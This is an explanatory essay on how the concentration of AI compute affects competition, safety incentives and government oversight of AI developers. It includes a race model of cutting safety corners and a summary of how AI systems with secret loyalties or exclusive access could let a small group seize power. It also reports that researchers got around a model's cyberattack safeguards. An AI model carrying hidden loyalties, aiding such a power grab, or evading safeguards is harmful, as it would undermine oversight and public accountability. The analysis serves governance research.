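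Scarcity makes this more plausible. In June 2026 Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Google was rationing access to a model, not withholding chips, and a real shortage explains it without any intent to harm Meta. Pichai's remark that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027 is more worrying for competition. Companies like Anthropic already have contracts for years ahead, so a new developer has to wait behind them even if the cloud companies treat everyone fairly.

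Google could also take compute back as contracts expire. If DeepMind had received every chip Google had running at the end of 2025, its compute would have slightly more than doubled. But Google would have given up a cloud business that took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82% more than a year earlier, and had $514 billion in unfilled orders.

### Evidence that developers can compete without owning chips

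Anthropic and OpenAI both reached the frontier on rented chips. SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents capacity to Google. An owner with a competing model may still prefer renting out its compute to keeping it for itself, though in this case the compute moved from a smaller developer to a larger one.

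New companies can also rent compute. David Silver, a prominent DeepMind researcher, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Jeff Dean, who started the TPU project, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. SemiAnalysis, as relayed by Tencent Technology, describes a pattern in which researchers leave Google, raise billions from investors, including Google's own venture fund, and spend the money on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Neither Ineffable Intelligence nor Discovery Loop has yet shown that it can match the leading developers.

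Hutcheson (2026) writes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that raising money was not the immediate obstacle for Anthropic either. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a newcomer without revenue would find it harder to persuade investors.

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. Models also get cheaper to run, and Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025. These gains help companies that are content to be a year or two behind much more than companies trying to reach the frontier, because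 the leaders use the same improvements and keep buying more chips.

Chinese developers have built models that are some months behind the frontier with less compute. All Chinese companies together owned only about a million H100e at the end of 2025, less than Anthropic alone was using. This comparison exaggerates their disadvantage, because Epoch AI counts neither smuggled chips nor compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate it cites is that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, which would not change the comparison much. Nobody has a good figure for the rented compute. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower already knows which approaches work.

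Concentration among users is probably more worrying than concentration among owners. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. If both companies kept up that pace from a 20% share, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last. Still, the two companies could leave little compute for other developers even though they own hardly any chips.

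### The 2023 forecast that Google would pull ahead

In a well-known August 2023 article, *Google Gemini Eats the World*, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would exceed the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, five times over by the end of the year, and by much more in 2024. It divided the industry into "GPU-rich" companies and "GPU-poor" ones, which it said were wasting their time trying to keep up. The forecast was mostly about computing power, but the title and the argument implied that Gemini would leave its competitors behind.

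Google built the largest fleet, but its lead in models was brief. SemiAnalysis judged Gemini 3 Pro the best model when it came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" in response. By May 2026, Pichai was conceding that Google was a bit behind in agentic coding and long tasks. In August, Google replaced the head of DeepMind, which The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) described as a shift of power at the top of the company.

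SemiAnalysis then went to the opposite extreme, writing that DeepMind was no longer strictly a frontier lab and had almost no chance of regaining the lead. It blamed very inefficient use of compute and the loss of researchers who specialised in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). Two months later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which put it back among the three leading developers, so this second judgment looks premature too.

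The 2023 forecast failed partly because it treated Google's chips as DeepMind's. By the end of 2025, Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind used about the same amount as OpenAI. Anthropic did as well or better with perhaps three quarters of DeepMind's compute. Among companies with about a million H100e or more, researchers and research decisions seem to matter at least as much as chip count. These comparisons don't show that a company could reach the frontier with a tenth as many chips.

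### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If concentration did reduce the number of frontier developers, it might benefit safety, because competitors in a race have a reason to skimp on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically.

Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

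Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. That is worthwhile if its chance of winning safely, s − Δ, exceeds the value of letting the leader win, (1 − e)s. Rearranging, the second team will undercut the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

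s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With half the enmity, the chance falls to 40%.

The model has two other versions. If teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). In both cases s cannot exceed 1. With full enmity, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

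| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, the risk rises with more teams and, more surprisingly, with more information. A team that knows its rivals are close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. In other cases, adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be good enough to win without sacrificing safety.

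The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. It assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety level, and it leaves out regulators, customers and agreements between teams. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company that causes a serious accident may lose business before anyone has won. Safety work can also make a product more useful, in which case it slows a developer less than the model assumes. Developers still have a basic incentive to cut corners when these factors are included, but its size depends heavily on them.

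Even if the model is right, concentrated compute may not reduce the number of teams that matter. Several teams can race on one owner's chips, as DeepMind and Anthropic do on Google's. Rising costs would also tend to drive out the weakest developers first. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team, so losing the fourth and fifth developers would not change it. Merging the top two would raise it if the third was well behind.

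A large lead creates a different danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have traditionally required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse. AI systems that do their work could remove that check. The paper describes three routes: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

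Having fewer developers makes exclusive access easier, since there are fewer comparable systems that others could use to resist or expose an abuse. One secretly compromised model could also spread through more of the government and economy. With several developers, a conspirator would have to deceive or control more organisations, though these dangers would remain, especially if the developers all sold to the same government or used the same model internally.

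In the race model, a large lead is good because it gives the leader time to be careful, but Davidson and colleagues argue that it gives whoever controls the leader an opportunity to take power. The race model leaves out this danger because it counts any safe win as a good outcome for the winner, however the winner uses the AI. A single developer would be safer only if outsiders could stop its leaders from abusing their power, which is harder to arrange once the competitors are gone. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that don't require more developers, including auditing for secret loyalties, giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems, and having developers disclose how they use their compute.

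## What concentrated compute lets governments and safety rules do

Governments can regulate AI developers through the chips they use, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide and only a few companies make or own them. Researchers call this compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

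Governments can control chips more easily than the data and algorithms that AI development also needs, because chips are physical objects. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and anyone with a copy can make another, so a government can't easily find every copy or take them back. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in a data centre that draws a lot of power. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, and an inspector can count chips and work out how much arithmetic they can do. Very few companies control some stages of chip production. Every TPU passes through Google, Broadcom or MediaTek, and TSMC, so those four companies' records could account for nearly all of them.

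Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute could help governments in three ways, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Governments could estimate this from public information, much as Epoch AI infers the size of Google's fleet from Broadcom's revenue. They could also require reports from developers and cloud companies, or keep an international register of chips. Epoch's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 80% too high, so an honest register would be a big improvement on such estimates.

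Allocation means influencing which AI systems get built, for instance by giving compute to beneficial projects or slowing the overall pace. Google already makes similar decisions when it divides TPUs among DeepMind, Search and cloud customers, but for its own commercial reasons.

Enforcement could go beyond denying chips to rule-breakers. One proposal would limit the connections between chips so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster. Another would block risky training runs unless several parties approved them. Limiting connections would remove one of the TPU's main advantages, since Google can join 9,216 Ironwood chips in a pod. Some of the paper's proposals still needed basic research in 2024, and its authors disagreed about which were desirable.

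### Whether compute still indicates capability

Compute governance works less well if developers can build dangerous systems with little compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of their rated speed. The H100's rated 16-bit speed is just under a petaflop, which puts the number closer to 38,000 at the same 34%. The same run would need about 16,400 Ironwoods, fewer than two full pods and about 1% of the compute Google had running at the end of 2025.

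Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less useful. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, and its developer would not have to report it. A threshold based on training also doesn't count the compute a developer uses later, when a model runs for longer on each answer.

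A government could lower the compute threshold, but it would have to watch many more companies, most of them harmless. Compute is still a good way to find the few developers at the frontier, but a much poorer measure of how dangerous a particular model is. Specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other rules for those.

### The cloud company as an intermediary

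Governments usually don't know what is running in a data centre, but the company that operates it knows quite a lot. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies do for AI roughly what banks do to prevent money laundering. The cloud companies would keep records, check who their customers are and what they are doing, and refuse service to those who break the rules. They would also protect models from theft, which they already do to some extent.

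Much of the necessary information is in the customer's bill. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which gives

operations = number of chips × rated speed × time × share of rated speed reached

Over 90 days, 16,400 Ironwoods can perform at most about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁶ at 34% of their rated speed. The cloud company can estimate the actual number more precisely using measurements from the chips, the traffic between them and their power use. Heim and colleagues think the company can probably also use such data to distinguish large training runs from inference.

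A cloud company cannot tell what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else, but this technique was not ready for general use in 2024. Cloud companies could easily close an account, but they had no comparable way to block one model without disrupting the customer's other work.

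A developer could evade the checks by splitting its training between cloud companies, so those companies would need to share some information. This matters for Anthropic, which already uses several clouds.

Heim and colleagues say that a company that owns data centres should not escape the rules by calling its own use "internal". They cite Google as an example of a company that builds data centres for its own AI products. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from faster AI development. They recommend more outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. In the longer term, they suggest rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of the developers they supply.

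### One training run in three settings

Suppose a developer uses 16,400 Ironwoods for 90 days. Neither paper compares the settings below, so the answers are inferences from the two papers and from public information about Anthropic's contracts.

| | DeepMind on Google's own TPUs | Anthropic on TPUs in Google's cloud | Anthropic on bought or leased TPUs at another company's site |
|---|---|---|---|
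| Who can see the run? | Google | Anthropic, and Google in outline | Anthropic, and the site's operators in part |
| Who can measure it? | Google | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic, and the operators roughly, from power use |
| Who can refuse it? | Google | Google, as far as the contract allows | Anthropic, once the chips are installed |
| Who can stop it? | Google | Anthropic or Google | Anthropic, or the operators by cutting power or access |

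When DeepMind trains a model, Google holds all the detailed records. Broadcom knows how many chips it sold and the electricity company knows how much power a site draws, but neither could identify a training run that uses 1% of the fleet. Outsiders would have to rely on Google's own reports, an inspection or a whistleblower.

When Anthropic trains a model on TPUs rented from Google, Google also has records of the training run. An investigator could compare Google's bills with what Anthropic reported. An investigator couldn't do this for DeepMind, because Google owns both the lab and the TPUs, so no second company has records.

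Google's conflicting interests limit the value of this check, though. Google has a strong reason not to report a problem because it is Anthropic's shareholder and supplier, but it is also a competitor and might gain from an unnecessary pause in Anthropic's training. Google's records would be useful to a regulator, but Google should not decide whether a run is safe.

The check is weaker when Anthropic trains on TPUs outside Google's cloud. The site's electricity meter would register the run's draw of about 28 megawatts, but not whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Fluidstack may learn more from maintaining the hardware, depending on its contract. Fluidstack and the site's owner could each cut off the chips, but both depend on Anthropic's business.

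Google and Broadcom could refuse to supply Anthropic's next chips, but this would do little to stop a training run already under way. If Broadcom owns the leased chips, it might be able to reclaim them after a breach of contract, but probably not quickly.

Selling TPUs therefore spreads control over chips without adding much outside oversight. Most of the control Google gives up goes to Anthropic, which in effect becomes its own cloud company. Heim and colleagues' rule about internal use would apply to Anthropic as it does to Google when DeepMind trains models. A reporting law that covered only companies renting out compute would miss both cases.

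### Rules on chips and clouds in late 2026

US export controls apply to chips above a certain performance, whoever designed them. The main threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Ironwood scores about 4,600 × 8, or 36,800, so a seller needs a licence to export it to China. The controls had little effect on TPUs while Google kept them all, because renting out remote access to a chip doesn't export it. They matter more now that Broadcom sells TPUs to other companies, since a buyer could resell them or move them abroad.

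The Biden administration also issued an "AI diffusion" rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The United States came close to giving cloud companies part of the role that Heim and colleagues propose. Executive Order 14110 told them to identify foreign customers who trained very large models and report them to the Commerce Department, which proposed detailed rules in 2024. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Cloud companies would not have had to report on American developers, who were to report their own training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department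 had finished the cloud rules. The European Union also relies on developers' own reports, requiring them to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Congress has been more interested in where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in a prohibited country. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). With location signals, a chip replies to a message from a server whose position is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

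The bill's progress also shows how chip companies can slow rules that affect them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

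In November, negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, when random ones would be better.

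Even a strict version would do little about the three training runs above. It would cover only chips sent abroad, not TPUs that stay in the United States, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

Proposals for international agreements go much further. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt common oversight rules. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). Seven Ironwood chips are about 16 H100e, and 164 Ironwood chips could reach the training limit in 90 days.

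Concentrated ownership would make the first count of chips easier, because Google, Broadcom and TSMC could supply most of the records for TPUs. Outside estimates would be too imprecise. The interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is 1.4 million H100e wide, enough for more than 80,000 clusters at MIRI's limit. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Better algorithms would make the limit harder to maintain, so MIRI's draft also restricts some AI research. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

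### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. This appears to have been the first use of that power against an American company, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors.

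Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). Taken literally, this would have forced Google, Amazon and Microsoft to choose between their military contracts and supplying Anthropic with compute. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher thought the ban went beyond the law but that the government could enforce it informally.

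The formal notice was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers of language models. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reported that the three companies kept offering Claude outside defence work. Anthropic's chip supply did not visibly suffer. In April, a month after the formal designation, it announced its multi-gigawatt TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom.

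Large owners of compute can resist rules that would make AI safer, but in this case their size may have helped protect a developer from political pressure. The Pentagon would have found it hard to do without all three cloud companies. The companies also had a lot of money at stake, and might not take the same risk for a smaller customer.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record of its reasons "slim". In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority found that the Pentagon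 reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent some military uses, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

### The order to withdraw two models

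The Commerce Department's action in June was much more effective. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about this on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

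The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Amazon has the same mixed interests in Anthropic as Google does. But it found the problem by testing Fable 5, which many other companies could have done, and there is no sign that it used its position as a cloud company to watch Anthropic's workloads. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own, since Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

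The government also did not need to control any chips, because Anthropic obeyed the order. The order left Anthropic's other models available and did not require it to stop training. Control of compute would matter more if a developer refused to comply, or if the government wanted to stop a model before it was finished.

Security experts disagreed with the government about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the weaknesses the method found were minor and that other public models could find them too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. The Commerce Department did not publish its order or reasons. It ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude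 Fable 5*, but Anthropic could at first release Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

According to Just Security, the order probably relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Sastry and colleagues had similarly recommended procedural safeguards for any control on compute.

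Those safeguards would matter even more if the government restricted access to compute. It could halt much of Anthropic's work, without the company's cooperation, by ordering Google, Amazon and Microsoft to close Anthropic's accounts. It could do so over a real danger or a political dispute. TPUs at other companies' sites would keep running until the government separately ordered Anthropic or the operators to shut them down. Selling TPUs to a developer therefore gives it some protection against misuse of this power, but also makes a justified order harder to enforce.
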